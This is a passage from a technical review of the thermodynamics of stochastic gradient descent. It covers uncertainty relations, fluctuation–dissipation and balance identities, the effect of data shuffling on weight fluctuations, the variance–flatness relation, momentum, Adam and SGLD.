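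The distance is the Wasserstein-2 distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. *Speed Limits for Deep Learning* (2023) derives this distance, the entropy production and the resulting speed limit for linear regression and for very wide networks, which behave almost linearly during training (the neural tangent kernel regime).

A simple case shows roughly how tight the limit is. A cloud of runs starts centred at θ = 1, already at its stationary width, on the loss ½θ² with η = 0.01 and isotropic noise. Its centre takes about 460 steps to reach 0.01, while the limit is about 196 steps. The temperature cancels out, so noisier training has the same limit. The formula is useful only while the distribution is still moving, because in a stationary state the distance is zero and the limit gives no constraint.

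Huang and Deng suggest a related bound for this phase. They associate high entropy production early in training with erasing the random initial weights, by analogy with Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum heat released by erasing a bit of information. They consider a quantitative version for practical training an open problem.

Thermodynamic uncertainty relations apply in the steady state. If J is a quantity that changes sign when a path runs backwards, such as the area swept out around a minimum, the standard relation is

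⟨J⟩²/Var(J) ≤ ⟨σ⟩/2

so a precisely measurable current requires a lot of entropy production. In the two-weight example at η = 0.01, the mean swept area over 1,000 steps is −2.5 and its variance is 4.06. The left side is 1.54, and the right side is 1.67. Swept area is therefore close to the best possible detector of this current. By the same relation, detecting any current at five standard deviations requires a mean σ of at least 50, or 15,000 steps here. At a mean of 50, the average of exp(−σ) over whole trajectories is far beyond measurement, which is why tests of the integral theorem have to cut the run into short pieces.

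The standard relation assumes continuous time and can fail for discrete steps. On the cycling ring, with a score of +1 for a clockwise hop and −1 for an anticlockwise one, the left side is 0.111 after one step and the right side is 0.104. Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Universal Thermodynamic Uncertainty Relation in Non-Equilibrium Dynamics*, derived a version for any Markov process. In a stationary state with reversible steps it becomes

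4⟨J⟩²/Var(J) ≤ ⟨exp(σ)⟩ − 1

which gives 0.444 ≤ 0.450 on the ring. Their general form also covers absolute irreversibility, where the standard relation is useless because σ is infinite. On the ring with only clockwise hops, both sides equal 9. It still needs some paths that are possible in both directions, so for SGD on a finite dataset it generally gives nothing. Ziyin and Ueda tested it on a simulated two-state system that was still relaxing, and found that how far the system was from stationary could limit the precision as much as the entropy production did. This would matter for a network that is still learning.

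Nobody appears to have tested an uncertainty relation on SGD. The closest work is Itin's lower bound, which he used to estimate the irreversibility of image networks. A test would also need an independent value of σ for the same network, and so far such values exist only for networks small enough that H and D can be calculated in full.

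## Balance relations that need stationarity but not equilibrium

The fluctuation theorems for total entropy production compare each training step with its reverse, but a real minibatch step almost never has a reverse. Another family of laws uses only the forward steps. If the distribution over parameters is stationary, the average of any function of θ is the same before and after a step, so we can choose a function, work out how one step changes it, and set the average change to zero. The resulting equations hold for SGD itself, with steps of any size and noise of any shape. They hold with or without a current, so we can use most of them to test whether training has settled, but not whether it has reached equilibrium.

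### Two relations from one step

The simplest choice is θ itself. One step changes it by −η∇L_B, so in a stationary state ⟨∇L⟩ = 0. Yaida derived a more useful relation from the squared length of θ, which changes in one step to

|θ′|² = |θ|² − 2ηθ·∇L_B + η²|∇L_B|²

The last two terms must cancel on average. If SGD draws each minibatch independently, ∇L_B averages to ∇L at every θ, which gives the first fluctuation–dissipation relation:

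⟨θ·∇L⟩ = (η/2)⟨|∇L_B|²⟩

The left side measures how strongly the loss pulls the parameters inwards, and the right side measures how strongly finite random steps push them outwards. The relation is exact for any learning rate, any shape of loss and any noise, provided the averages are finite. The choice of origin for θ doesn't matter, because ⟨∇L⟩ = 0. Near a quadratic minimum, the relation implies that the average loss exceeds the minimum by (η/4)⟨|∇L_B|²⟩.

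The relation gives the correct variance of θ in the earlier one-weight example, where each minibatch has a random slope of variance 1 and a random curvature of mean 1 and variance 1. If V is the variance of θ, the left side is V and the right side is (η/2)(1 + 2V). Setting them equal at η = 0.5 gives V = 0.5, the true value. The SDE's value of 0.33 does not satisfy the relation, because it makes the right side 0.42.

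The second relation comes from the loss. Expanding the loss after one step in powers of η and setting its average change to zero gives

⟨|∇L|²⟩ = (η/2)⟨∇L_BᵀH∇L_B⟩ + terms in η², η³ and so on

The full series is exact where it converges. The later terms contain third and higher derivatives of the loss, which are impractical to calculate for a network, so researchers keep only the first term. The first term alone is exact for a quadratic loss. For any other loss, a mismatch could mean either that training has not settled or that the dropped terms matter.

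Both relations apply only once training has settled. Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, used the same discrete update to derive equations, to first order in η, for how the mean and covariance of θ change during training. They assumed a nearly Gaussian distribution, and their equations failed in simulations where the distribution was far from Gaussian. At a quadratic minimum, setting the change in covariance to zero recovers Yaida's first relation in matrix form. Unlike the standard SDE, the equations include the instability at curvature 2/η. Differences in curvature between minibatches lower this threshold, which is why the one-weight example becomes unstable at η = 1 instead of η = 2.

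### A test of whether training has settled

Yaida checked the relations on a small fully connected network trained on MNIST without momentum and a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with momentum 0.9. With momentum, the right side of the first relation becomes (η/2)(1 + β)⟨|v|²⟩, where β is the momentum and v the velocity. He trained each network for 100 epochs at η = 0.1, then continued at a series of other learning rates. At each point in a run, he averaged both sides over the second half of the run up to that point. The two averages converged at every learning rate, but took longer at smaller ones.

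For the second relation, he plotted ⟨|∇L|²⟩ against η. If the curvature and the noise are constant, the plot is a straight line through the origin. The digit network's plot followed a straight line up to about η = 0.01, but the image network's plot departed from the line near η = 0.001. The quadratic theory that gives the current around a minimum is therefore unreliable for the image network except at very small learning rates.

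The first test is narrower than it looks. During training, Yaida measured the left side with the minibatch gradient, as θ·∇L_B. Adding up the formula for |θ′|² over k steps gives

average of (η/2)|∇L_B|² − average of θ·∇L_B = (|θ_end|² − |θ_start|²)/(2ηk)

This is exact for any sequence of minibatches, which explains why the two sides could converge even though Yaida shuffled the data instead of drawing each minibatch independently. The gap between the averages depends only on how much |θ|² changed during the window. A persistent gap shows that training is not stationary. If the averages agree, the length of θ has stopped changing much, but θ could still be moving at constant length. Yaida cautions that such relations are necessary for stationarity but not sufficient.

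We can make the test stricter by measuring θ from its position at the start of the window. The gap is then |θ_end − θ_start|²/(2ηk). In a stationary state with finite variance, the squared distance levels off and the gap shrinks as 1/k. If the squared distance grows in proportion to k, the gap stays constant. Kunin and colleagues saw roughly this kind of growth in their ImageNet networks.

Yaida also used the first relation to set the learning rate. At the end of each epoch, his scheduler compares the two averages. If they agree within 1%, it lowers η by 10% and restarts the averages. In effect, this lowers the learning rate when the length of θ levels off. On both networks, trained without momentum for this test, the scheduler eventually reached accuracy similar to that of a preset schedule that divided η by 10 every 100 epochs. It did better than AMSGrad, a variant of Adam.

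### The same averages with and without a current

Yaida's first relation is the sum over parameters of a more detailed one, which comes from keeping the average of θᵢθⱼ constant:

⟨θᵢ∂ⱼL⟩ + ⟨θⱼ∂ᵢL⟩ = η⟨∂ᵢL_B ∂ⱼL_B⟩

Here ∂ᵢ is the derivative with respect to parameter i. Stationarity fixes the sum of the two averages on the left but not their difference. The difference gives the current, because θ sweeps out an average area of (η/2)(⟨θⱼ∂ᵢL⟩ − ⟨θᵢ∂ⱼL⟩) per step in the plane of the two parameters. Near a minimum, this area is the entry Cᵢⱼ of the circulation matrix.

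The usual relations give little information about a current, as the two-weight example with curvatures 1 and 3 shows. For small steps, the table compares correlated noise, which produces a clockwise flow, with independent noise of the same strength.

| Average | Correlated noise | Independent noise |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨θ·∇L⟩ | 2 | 2 |
| ⟨\|∇L\|²⟩ | 4 | 4 |
| ⟨θ₂∂₁L⟩ | 0.25 | 0 |
| ⟨θ₁∂₂L⟩ | 0.75 | 0 |
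| C₁₂/η | −0.25 | 0 |

Both systems satisfy both of Yaida's relations, with the same values on each side. To detect the current, he would have needed to record the two averages in the third and fourth rows separately for chosen pairs of directions.

### Weight decay against perpendicular steps

In a scale-invariant network, perpendicular gradient steps lengthen the weight vector w and weight decay shortens it. One step with weight decay λ changes the squared length r² = |w|² to (1 − ηλ)²r² + η²|∇L_B|². In a stationary state, the average amount that weight decay removes must equal the amount that gradient steps add:

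(2ηλ − η²λ²)⟨r²⟩ = η²⟨|∇L_B|²⟩

If we count weight decay as part of the loss, this norm balance is Yaida's first relation. The rest of the gradient is perpendicular to w, so it contributes nothing to the left side.

For example, let η = λ = 0.1, and suppose that the squared minibatch gradient is always 0.25 when r = 1. At other lengths it is 0.25/r², because the gradient shrinks as the weights grow. The balance is then 0.0199r² = 0.0025/r², so r settles at about 0.60.

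Itin showed that the balance holds separately for each scale-invariant group of weights, such as the weights feeding one channel of a normalised convolutional layer, even if other parts of the network are not scale-invariant. When the optimizer averages past gradients, the stored average is no longer perpendicular to w, because w has moved since those gradients were calculated. This multiplies the right side by (1 + q)/(1 − q), with q = β(1 − ηλ), and the stored average replaces ∇L_B. At β = 0.9 and small ηλ, the factor is about 19. Averaging independent gradients also divides their mean square by about 19, so the averaging barely changes the length of w.

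In 114 of Itin's training runs on image networks, the two sides of the balance had a median ratio of 1.004. But with SGD or averaged gradients, runs that differed only in their random seeds settled at values of r² 3–10% apart, several times the measurement error, so the agreement does not imply that the runs reached the same state. Either the runs were too short or they had reached different stationary states.

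The norm balance does not rule out currents either. Itin simulated two coupled scale-invariant groups, each with its own noise temperature, and both satisfied the balance exactly in every case. The current was almost zero when the temperatures were within 1% of each other. It was about 64 times as large when they differed by a factor of 2.1, and about 109 times as large when they differed by a factor of 4.2, within 2% of his theory.

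### Noise balance between two layers

The cancellation that drives the network predicting uwx towards |u| = |w| has a counterpart for whole layers. ReLU, the most common activation, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Multiplying a unit's outgoing weights u by a positive number c and dividing its incoming weights w by c therefore doesn't change the network's output. The key and query matrices in a transformer's attention layers often have the same symmetry.

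Since a small rescaling does not change any minibatch loss, the minibatch gradients g_u and g_w satisfy u·g_u = w·g_w. The cross terms therefore cancel again:

|u′|² − |w′|² = |u|² − |w|² + η²(|g_u|² − |g_w|²)

In a stationary state, therefore, ⟨|g_u|²⟩ = ⟨|g_w|²⟩. This relation is exact for the discrete algorithm. The law of balance, which Ziyin and colleagues derived from the SDE, includes only the random part of the gradients, so it requires the total gradient noise in u to equal that in w. A second-order version also includes the squared mean gradients and, for minibatches of one example, gives the same condition as the exact relation.

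The law balances the gradient noise, not the weights. Suppose the gradient noise in u has 16 times the total variance of the gradient noise in w. Doubling u and halving w divides the variance for u by 4 and multiplies the variance for w by 4, which makes them equal. No other rescaling does this, so the law selects one point on the curve of equivalent solutions. When u and w are whole layers rather than single weights, the ratio of their lengths at that point depends on the noise.

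Ziyin and colleagues tested this on a ReLU network with 200 hidden units, which they trained to reproduce 20 inputs from noisy targets. The lengths of the two layers became only roughly equal, but the two noise terms converged to the same value. With weight decay, the exact relation changes to

(2ηλ − η²λ²)⟨|u|² − |w|²⟩ = η²⟨|g_u|² − |g_w|²⟩

so the stationary state is a compromise between equal noise and equal lengths.

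Without noise, gradient descent in the limit of small steps conserves |u|² − |w|², so the solution it reaches depends on the starting weights. Given enough time, even weak noise removes this dependence, unless the noise dies out first. Balance can hold before training has settled, because both noise terms can keep changing together while their difference stays near zero. It can also hold without a probability current, as it does in the exactly solved diagonal network.

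### The loss balance and its remainder

The second relation drops terms that are hard to calculate, but their total is easy to measure. A step Δθ changes the loss by a slope term ∇L·Δθ, a curvature term ½ΔθᵀHΔθ and a remainder, which is the total of the dropped terms. For example, a step from θ = 1 to 0.9 on the loss θ⁴ changes the loss by −0.3439. The slope term is −0.4 and the curvature term is 0.06, so the remainder is −0.0039, or −6.5% of the curvature term.

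Itin writes the step as −ηu, where u includes weight decay and any averaging of gradients. Setting the average change in the loss to zero gives the loss balance:

⟨∇L·u⟩ = (η/2)⟨uᵀHu⟩ + ⟨remainder⟩/η

For plain SGD without weight decay, the left side is ⟨|∇L|²⟩, and the remainder contains every term the truncated relation omits. If the average loss is still changing by d per step, we subtract d/η from the right side.

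Itin tested the loss balance in 20 runs of plain SGD on CIFAR-10. The ratio of the balance's left side to its curvature term ranged from 0.27 to 1.02, and the separately measured remainder predicted this ratio with a typical error of 0.04. Because the balance is an identity, this agreement is a check on the measurements but not on any theory of training.

Itin measured the remainder in ReLU networks and in networks that used Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. In a thin ResNet-18 at ηλ = 10⁻⁴, the Softplus remainder fell from 4.8% of the curvature term over the whole step to 0.3% over the first sixteenth, as a smooth loss implies. The ReLU remainder fell only from 10.5% to 9.3%. Some ReLU units switch on or off during a step, and each switch adds curvature that the Hessian from automatic differentiation does not include. In one more ordinary ResNet-18, this Hessian overestimated the curvature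 along the step by a factor of about four. Covariances and currents calculated from it could therefore be wrong for ReLU networks, even when the steps are small.

### How curvature changes along the path

The case with averaged gradients needs another identity. Itin's optimizer stores a gradient average a, updates it to a′ = βa + (1 − β)∇L_B before each step, then moves the weights by −ηa′ and applies weight decay. The curvature along the update is K = ⟨a′ᵀHa′⟩. On a quadratic loss, K has a value K₀ that depends only on β, the curvature and the gradients.

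Expanding K produces the term β²⟨aᵀHa⟩. The vector a produced the previous step, and H is the Hessian at the end of that step. In a stationary state, ⟨aᵀHa⟩ therefore equals K plus the average change in curvature along one step:

ΔK = ⟨a′ᵀ[H(θ′) − H(θ)]a′⟩

K now appears on both sides, and solving for it gives the curvature-transport identity:

K = K₀ + [β²/(1 − β²)] ΔK + X

The mixed term X measures how much the correlation between the stored average and the current gradient differs from its value for a quadratic loss. The identity does not assume a quadratic loss, Gaussian noise or small steps. At β = 0.9, ΔK is multiplied by 4.3, because the optimizer keeps reusing a direction while the curvature along it changes. If the curvature along a step falls by 4% of K, K is about 15% below K₀.

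Most balance relations cannot distinguish equilibrium from a stationary state with a current, but this one partly can. Without weight decay, ΔK is the average of Itin's time-asymmetry observable A divided by η², so a nonzero ΔK is evidence of irreversibility, with the same caveat about slow drift.

### Which approximations held on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Itin measured every term of these identities in the 24 convolutional-network runs that he also used for his lower bound on irreversibility. At 32 saved points in each run, he sampled 64 possible next steps and calculated the loss, gradient and curvature before and after each one. Both identities held within measurement error. K was 3–22% below K₀ in the ten combinations of network and settings in which no channels had collapsed. ΔK was negative in all 12 combinations, and in the Softplus networks it explained the whole gap between K and K₀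 within measurement error.

In the ReLU networks, ΔK explained only part of the shortfall in one setting on each dataset. It explained 12 percentage points of the 22% shortfall on CIFAR-10 and about 2 points of the 9% shortfall on CIFAR-100. The identity implies that the rest comes from the mixed term X, but direct measurements of X were too noisy to confirm this.

The approximations did less well than the identities. Some of these tests also use his other runs, with plain SGD and with AdamW.

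| Approximation | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic loss with finite steps, predicting the spread of weights in the three steepest directions under plain SGD | Curvatures up to about half the stability limit 2/η | At 70–95% of the limit, the spread was half the prediction |
| Remainder of one step, predicting ⟨\|∇L\|²⟩ with averaged gradients or AdamW | None of the eight runs tested | Predicted 0.91–0.99 of the quadratic value, measured 0.71–0.91 |
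| Remainder proportional to the cube of the step length | Softplus on CIFAR-10 | Softplus on CIFAR-100. For ReLU on CIFAR-10, it predicted K/K₀ of 0.36–0.42, but the measured value was 0.78–0.97 |
| Remainder with cubic and quartic parts | Softplus on both datasets, within 1% | ReLU on both datasets |

In the thin ResNet, ⟨|∇L|²⟩ was 8–50% above the standard SDE's prediction with plain SGD and 3–37% below it with averaged gradients or AdamW. A single corrected temperature can't fix both errors, because they have different causes. The excess with plain SGD comes from finite steps near the stability limit, while the shortfall with averaged gradients comes mainly from the change in curvature along the path.

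The curvature-transport identity and the loss balance include terms for drift, so they also hold in runs that have not settled, and their accuracy is not evidence of stationarity. Drift can still change the size of the individual terms. In one of the ReLU runs on CIFAR-100 that Itin extended, the part of the shortfall that ΔK did not explain was −3.5% (standard error 4.5%) after 400,000 steps and 9.2% (standard error 2.0%) after 2 million steps.

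## What changes with the training details

The fluctuation theorems and balance relations hold for broad classes of training rules, so they give little information about where the weights fluctuate, how widely, and in which directions. These depend on seemingly minor choices. For example, shuffling the data can shrink the variance of the weights by a factor of 10,000 compared with drawing each minibatch afresh.

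### One epoch at a time

Adhikari and colleagues derived the long-run distribution for sampling with replacement (independent draws) and without replacement (shuffled data). With shuffling, the weights form a Markov chain only from one epoch to the next, because each epoch starts with a fresh shuffle.

To find the rule for this chain, let g_t and H_t be the gradient and Hessian of the minibatch at step t, both taken at the point θ where the epoch starts. If the weights move little during the epoch, the gradient at step t is g_t plus H_t times the movement so far. Adding up the n steps gives

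θ_next ≈ θ − η Σₜ g_t + η² Σₜ Σ_{s<t} H_t g_s

The first sum equals n∇L whatever the order of the minibatches, because the epoch uses every example exactly once. Only the double sum is random, since it depends on the order, and it is smaller by a factor of η. If the minibatches were drawn independently, the first sum would also be random.

The average of the double sum changes the loss that the chain descends. In slightly rearranged form, the effective loss for a whole epoch is

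L̂ = nL − (ηn(n − 1)/4) × [|∇L|² − tr G/(M − 1)]

plus terms of higher order in η. Here tr G is the total variance of the gradients of individual examples. The |∇L|² term doesn't move a minimum of L, because its slope is zero there. The tr G term does, and it pushes the weights towards places where the examples agree more.

The fluctuations of the double sum give the diffusion matrix for one epoch:

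D̂ ≈ ((ηn)⁴/24) HVVᵀH

Each column of V is one example's gradient divided by M. With replacement, the matrix for one step is D ≈ (η²n/2)VVᵀ, so D̂ ≈ (η²n³/12)HDH. The factor n³/12 comes from the order of the minibatches. If all of them have nearly the same Hessian, the double sum is H times a weighted sum of the gradients, with weight n − 1 for the first minibatch and 0 for the last. The variance of these n weights is about n²/12. The full expression for D̂ has several more terms, but this one dominated in every numerical example Adhikari and colleagues tried.

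Two training examples are enough to see the effect. Let example A have the loss ½(θ − 1)² and example B the loss (3/2)(θ + 1/3)². The minimum of their average is at θ = 0. With minibatches of one example and η = 0.1, two steps from θ = 0 can end in four places:

| Order of examples | θ after two steps | Possible when SGD shuffles? |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.19 | No |
| B, B | −0.17 | No |
| A, B | −0.03 | Yes |
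| B, A | 0.01 | Yes |

Shuffling removes the two large excursions. The two remaining end points average −0.01 instead of 0, and this difference is the shift in the effective loss. At η = 0.01, independent draws spread the weight around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.050. With shuffling, the weight at the end of each epoch is centred on −0.0025 with a standard deviation of 0.0007, so the true minimum is 3.5 standard deviations from the centre.

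Adhikari and colleagues saw this displacement in their seven-parameter regression network, where the centre of the shuffled distribution agreed well with the calculated minimum of L̂. On average, shuffled runs still ended closer to the minimum of L than runs with independent draws, because they fluctuated much less.

### How much smaller the fluctuations are

Consider a direction with curvature h in which the noise is uncorrelated with the other directions. By the covariance equation, the variance with replacement is D/(ηh). For the epoch-by-epoch chain, the pull towards the minimum is n times as strong and D̂ replaces D, so the variance is D̂/(ηnh) = ηn²hD/12. Dividing the second by the first gives

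variance at epoch ends / variance with replacement = (ηnh)²/12

At ηnh = 0.03, this is 7.5 × 10⁻⁵.

In simulations, the covariances with and without replacement differed by almost four orders of magnitude for the regression network and about four for the digit classifier. The formula gives the right size for the regression network. Each of its 200 data points adds 1/0.1² = 100 to the curvature along the output bias, for a total of about 20,000. With η = 10⁻⁷ and n = 20, ηnh is 0.04 and the ratio is 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. This is only a rough check, because the ratio differs between directions and the output bias direction is not an eigenvector of the Hessian.

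In matrix form, the formula for D̂ gives a covariance at epoch ends of (η²n²/12)HΣH, where Σ is the covariance with replacement. The distribution of epoch-end weights therefore has the same shape as the distribution with replacement after every displacement is multiplied by (ηn/√12)H. This change of coordinates can't create or remove a current or change the mean entropy production, so one shuffled epoch produces as much entropy on average as n independent steps. At ηnh = 0.03, shuffling reduces the variance by a factor of 13,000 without changing the mean entropy production per epoch. These results assume constant curvature and noise, and a small ηnh.

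Changing η and m by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged, since it depends on ηn = ηM/m. Doubling the dataset size M at fixed η and m changes the ratio, because it has almost no effect on the variance with replacement but quadruples the variance at epoch ends. The epoch-by-epoch description doesn't apply to runs that use each example at most once, as some very large training runs do.

### Correlated noise within an epoch

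A variance recorded only at epoch ends is the smallest that shuffling produces. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, averaged over every step instead. If the weights barely move, the noise in one epoch must add up to zero, so noise in one direction makes later noise in the opposite direction slightly more likely. With n steps per epoch, they calculated the correlation between two noise terms k steps apart as −(n − k)/(n(n − 1)), for k between 1 and n. These correlations are tiny, but there are many of them.

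With shuffled data, a weight in a nearly flat direction moves away during the epoch and returns almost to its starting point, like a random walk constrained to end where it began. Its variance is largest halfway through the epoch. Averaged over all steps, the variance is ηnh/3 times its value under sampling with replacement, or 1% of that value at ηnh = 0.03, where η is the learning rate, n the number of steps per epoch and h the curvature. In a steep direction, the effect of each noisy update decays long before the epoch ends, so shuffling hardly matters. For constant noise, small steps and no momentum, the ratio of the variance with shuffling to the variance with replacement at epoch ends is 1 − (2/x)tanh(x/2) with x = ηnh, which is about x²/12 when x is small.

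| ηnh | Variance at epoch ends | Variance averaged over all steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.000075 | 0.0099 |
| 0.3 | 0.0074 | 0.093 |
| 1 | 0.076 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

All values are fractions of the variance under sampling with replacement. Kühn and Rosenow place the crossover between flat and steep behaviour at ηnh = 3, or at h = 3(1 − β)/(ηn) with momentum β.

They tested the theory on LeNet, a small convolutional network with about 137,000 weights, trained on CIFAR-10 with momentum 0.9 and minibatches of 50. After 100 epochs, they held the learning rate at 7 × 10⁻⁴ and recorded the weights for 20 more epochs along the 5,000 steepest axes of the Hessian. The crossover was at a curvature of about 0.43, and only 35 of the axes were above it. Below it, the variance of the weights grew as the curvature to the power 1.08, close to the predicted 1. When they instead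 drew minibatches with replacement during those 20 epochs, the variance was nearly constant over a much wider range of curvatures, falling only in the flattest directions, where 20,000 steps were too few for the weights to spread out fully.

This control is good evidence that shuffling caused the pattern in LeNet. The loss fluctuations along the 5,000 axes were also 62% lower than they would be if the variance were the same in every direction. However, the weights were still drifting at a roughly constant speed, and Kühn and Rosenow subtracted this drift before calculating the variances. They warn that over longer periods the drift changes speed, which could make the variances in flat directions larger than the theory predicts.

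Their crossover also explains why Kunin and colleagues found that a ResNet on ImageNet spread equally along the steepest and thirtieth steepest axes, although they presumably shuffled the data. With Kunin and colleagues' default learning rate and momentum and about 5,000 steps per epoch, the crossover curvature is 0.6. Both axes oscillated, which requires a curvature above about 26, so both were far above the crossover, where shuffling has little effect.

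### The inverse variance–flatness relation

Shuffling may also help explain the inverse variance–flatness relation, Feng and Tu's 2021 finding that weights fluctuate more in steep directions than in flat ones. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), they used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the recorded weights varied most. Along each direction, they measured the flatness F as the distance between the nearest points on either side of the minimum where the loss is e (about 2.72) times its minimum value. The variance fell approximately as F⁻⁴.

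For a quadratic loss, F is proportional to 1/√h, so F⁻⁴ is proportional to h². The cut-off at e times the minimum loss is a convention. *Dropout in Training Neural Networks* (2021), which studied the relation with dropout noise, set it at twice the minimum loss, which changes F for a quadratic loss only by a constant factor of 1.3.

The table compares the measured power with the power expected from several processes. For the SGD rows, the gradient noise is assumed to be proportional to the Hessian.

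| Process | Variance grows as | In terms of flatness |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbs distribution for L | 1/h | F² |
| SGD with replacement | Constant | No dependence |
| Shuffled SGD, all steps, flat directions | h | F⁻² |
| Shuffled SGD, epoch ends, flat directions | h² | F⁻⁴ |
| Earthquake model | h | F⁻² |
| Feng and Tu's measurements | About h² | About F⁻⁴ |

The epoch-end row matches the measured power, but probably by coincidence. Kühn and Rosenow's comparison with Feng and Tu uses weights recorded at every step, for which shuffling gives only F⁻².

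They attribute the rest of the steepness to the principal components. With a limited number of steps, the measured covariance has random errors, and choosing the directions of largest measured variance selects for those errors. They simulated 12,000 steps of SGD in 2,500 dimensions, with the same curvature and noise in every direction, and the principal components still showed strongly unequal variances. They also compared the two methods on the 450 weights of LeNet's first layer, trained without weight decay. The variance grew as the curvature to the power 1.02 along the Hessian axes and 1.54 along the principal components. The choice of axes therefore explains part of the gap, though it didn't bring the power up to 2.

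A second explanation is that the noise gets stronger as the landscape becomes less flat. *Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a conference abstract that cites Feng and Tu's papers, derives this relationship and concludes that SGD acts like annealing with a temperature that adjusts to the landscape. For small independent steps, the variance is D/(ηh), so the noise would have to grow as h² to give a variance proportional to F⁻², and as h³ to give F⁻⁴. In trained networks, the measured noise mostly grows roughly in proportion to h, so this explanation is hard to support unless shuffling also contributes.

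Gross and colleagues give a third explanation, the coupling between a network's layers. They drew their minibatches mainly with replacement, so shuffling is not the only possible cause, though it was the main one in LeNet.

Feng and Tu argued that the relation is critical for finding flat minima, but the measurement compares directions around a single solution. Whether SGD is more likely to reach one solution than another depends on how it moves between them, and a network could show the relation without ever leaving the first basin it enters.

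### The earthquake model

Adhikari and colleagues' earthquake model takes each gradient at a point displaced by random noise of size ζ. It reproduces the relation without any current. Near a minimum, one step is −ηHδ − ηζHz, where z is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers drawn anew at each step.

To see why the model is in equilibrium, we can write the pull Hδ as H² × H⁻¹δ. The vector H⁻¹δ is the gradient of a different loss, ½δᵀH⁻¹δ, which is flat where L is steep and steep where L is flat. The matrix that scales the drift is now ηH², and the diffusion matrix is η²ζ²H²/2. These are proportional, so the Einstein relation holds and the stationary distribution is exp(−β_q × ½δᵀH⁻¹δ), up to a constant, where β_q is an inverse temperature (not the momentum). The relation requires ηH² = β_q × η²ζ²H²/2, which gives

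β_q = 2/(ηζ²)

The paper prints the inverse, ηζ²/2. The correct value is β_q = 2/(ηζ²), because the covariance equation gives a variance of ηζ²h/2 along a direction of curvature h, and this equals h/β_q only with that value. With η = 10⁻⁷, ζ = 10⁻⁴ and h = 20,000, the standard deviation is about 3 × 10⁻⁶, whereas the printed value would make it about 6 × 10⁹. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, which depends only on the proportionality.

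Adhikari and colleagues suggest that the relation in both SGD and the earthquake model comes from overshooting, in which a random push leaves the weights on a steep wall and the strong restoring force throws them across the valley. The earthquake model supports this mechanism, but its noise is much simpler than minibatch noise.

The model also resembles a real training method. Northeastern University's *Noise Stability Optimization for Flat Minima With Optimal Convergence Rates* describes an algorithm that adds random noise to the weights before computing each gradient. This penalises the sum of the curvatures, and the algorithm uses the symmetry of the noise to reduce its variance. If each step averaged the gradients at θ + ζz and θ − ζz, the random parts would cancel exactly on a quadratic loss, so both the fluctuations and the relation would vanish.

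### Momentum and adaptive optimizers

In Kühn and Rosenow's formulas, momentum β acts like a larger learning rate, η/(1 − β), when steps are small. Raising β from 0 to 0.9 at fixed η therefore multiplies the variance by 10 in steep directions, where it is proportional to the learning rate, and by 100 in the flat directions of shuffled training, where it is proportional to the learning rate squared. Momentum also raises the curvature at which training on a quadratic loss becomes unstable, from 2/η to 2(1 + β)/η. These results assume constant curvature, so they leave out the curvature transport that Itin measured.

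Wu and colleagues showed that SGD with momentum doesn't in general satisfy detailed balance, and that any steady state differs from the Gibbs distribution. For the positions alone, the condition for a current around a minimum is the same as without momentum: the noise must correlate two Hessian axes with different curvatures. But momentum weakens this current. In the mass-and-friction approximation that Kunin and colleagues used, the area swept in the plane of axes i and j falls by a factor of

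1 + μ(hᵢ − hⱼ)²/(2γ²(hᵢ + hⱼ))

where μ = η(1 + β)/2 is the mass and γ = 1 − β is the friction. At η = 10⁻⁴ and β = 0.9, the factor is 1.1 for a flat direction paired with one of curvature 26, and about 5.8 if the steeper curvature is 1,000. The weights oscillate so quickly along the steep axis that they lose their correlation with the flat one.

Adaptive optimizers such as Adam give each weight its own learning rate, and Adhikari and colleagues leave them to future work. A simplified version, which multiplies the gradient by a fixed positive matrix A, is tractable. Rescaling the weights by A^(−1/2) turns it into plain SGD with a different Hessian and noise, so the stationary current is zero exactly when HAG = GAH, where H is the original Hessian and G is the original noise covariance. If the noise is proportional to the Hessian, the current is zero for any A. Otherwise, A can create, strengthen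 or remove a current. The choice A = G⁻¹, which Mandt and colleagues recommended for sampling, always removes it.

Adam goes about halfway to preconditioning with A = G⁻¹, the inverse of the gradient noise covariance. Near a minimum, where noise dominates the gradients, Adam divides each weight's update by roughly the standard deviation of its gradient, whereas G⁻¹ divides by the variance. If two weights have independent gradient noise with variances 1 and 16, their temperatures are in the ratio 1 to 16 under plain SGD, 1 to 4 under Adam, and 1 to 1 with A = G⁻¹. Because the temperatures still differ under Adam, a loss that couples the two weights will drive a current.

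Batch size also matters less under Adam. A weight's temperature is proportional to η/√m, rather than η/m as under plain SGD, because Adam partly compensates for the smaller noise of larger minibatches. When m doubles, η must therefore increase by a factor of √2, rather than 2, to keep the distribution unchanged. In practice A changes during training, and it depends on the same gradients that move the weights. The fixed-A calculation is reliable only if A changes slowly compared with the weights.

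### Equilibrium by design

Bayesian methods, unlike most applications, need the long-run distribution to have a particular shape. They aim to sample networks from the posterior, so that disagreement among the networks shows how uncertain a prediction is. Adhikari and colleagues propose running ordinary SGD to reach a minimum, then switching to a modified rule whose stationary distribution is the posterior. They scale the loss L so that the posterior is proportional to exp(−L), a Gibbs distribution at temperature 1.

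The standard rule for the second stage is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which draws minibatches with replacement and adds Gaussian noise of variance 2η to every weight at every step. The diffusion matrix becomes ηI + D. D is proportional to η², so it becomes negligible compared with ηI as η shrinks, and the Einstein relation then holds. At any finite η, the minibatch noise makes the distribution wider than the posterior. The relative error in the variance is proportional to η, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior is proportional to η².

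*Identifiable learning of dissipative dynamics* proposes estimating entropy production from recorded SGLD trajectories and using it to choose a minibatch size that balances sampling bias against the amount of computation. But samples can be biased even when entropy production is zero. In linear regression with correctly specified noise, D is proportional to H, so there is no current around the minimum, yet SGLD still overestimates the variance by about ηn/2 in every direction. An estimate of entropy production would not detect this bias.

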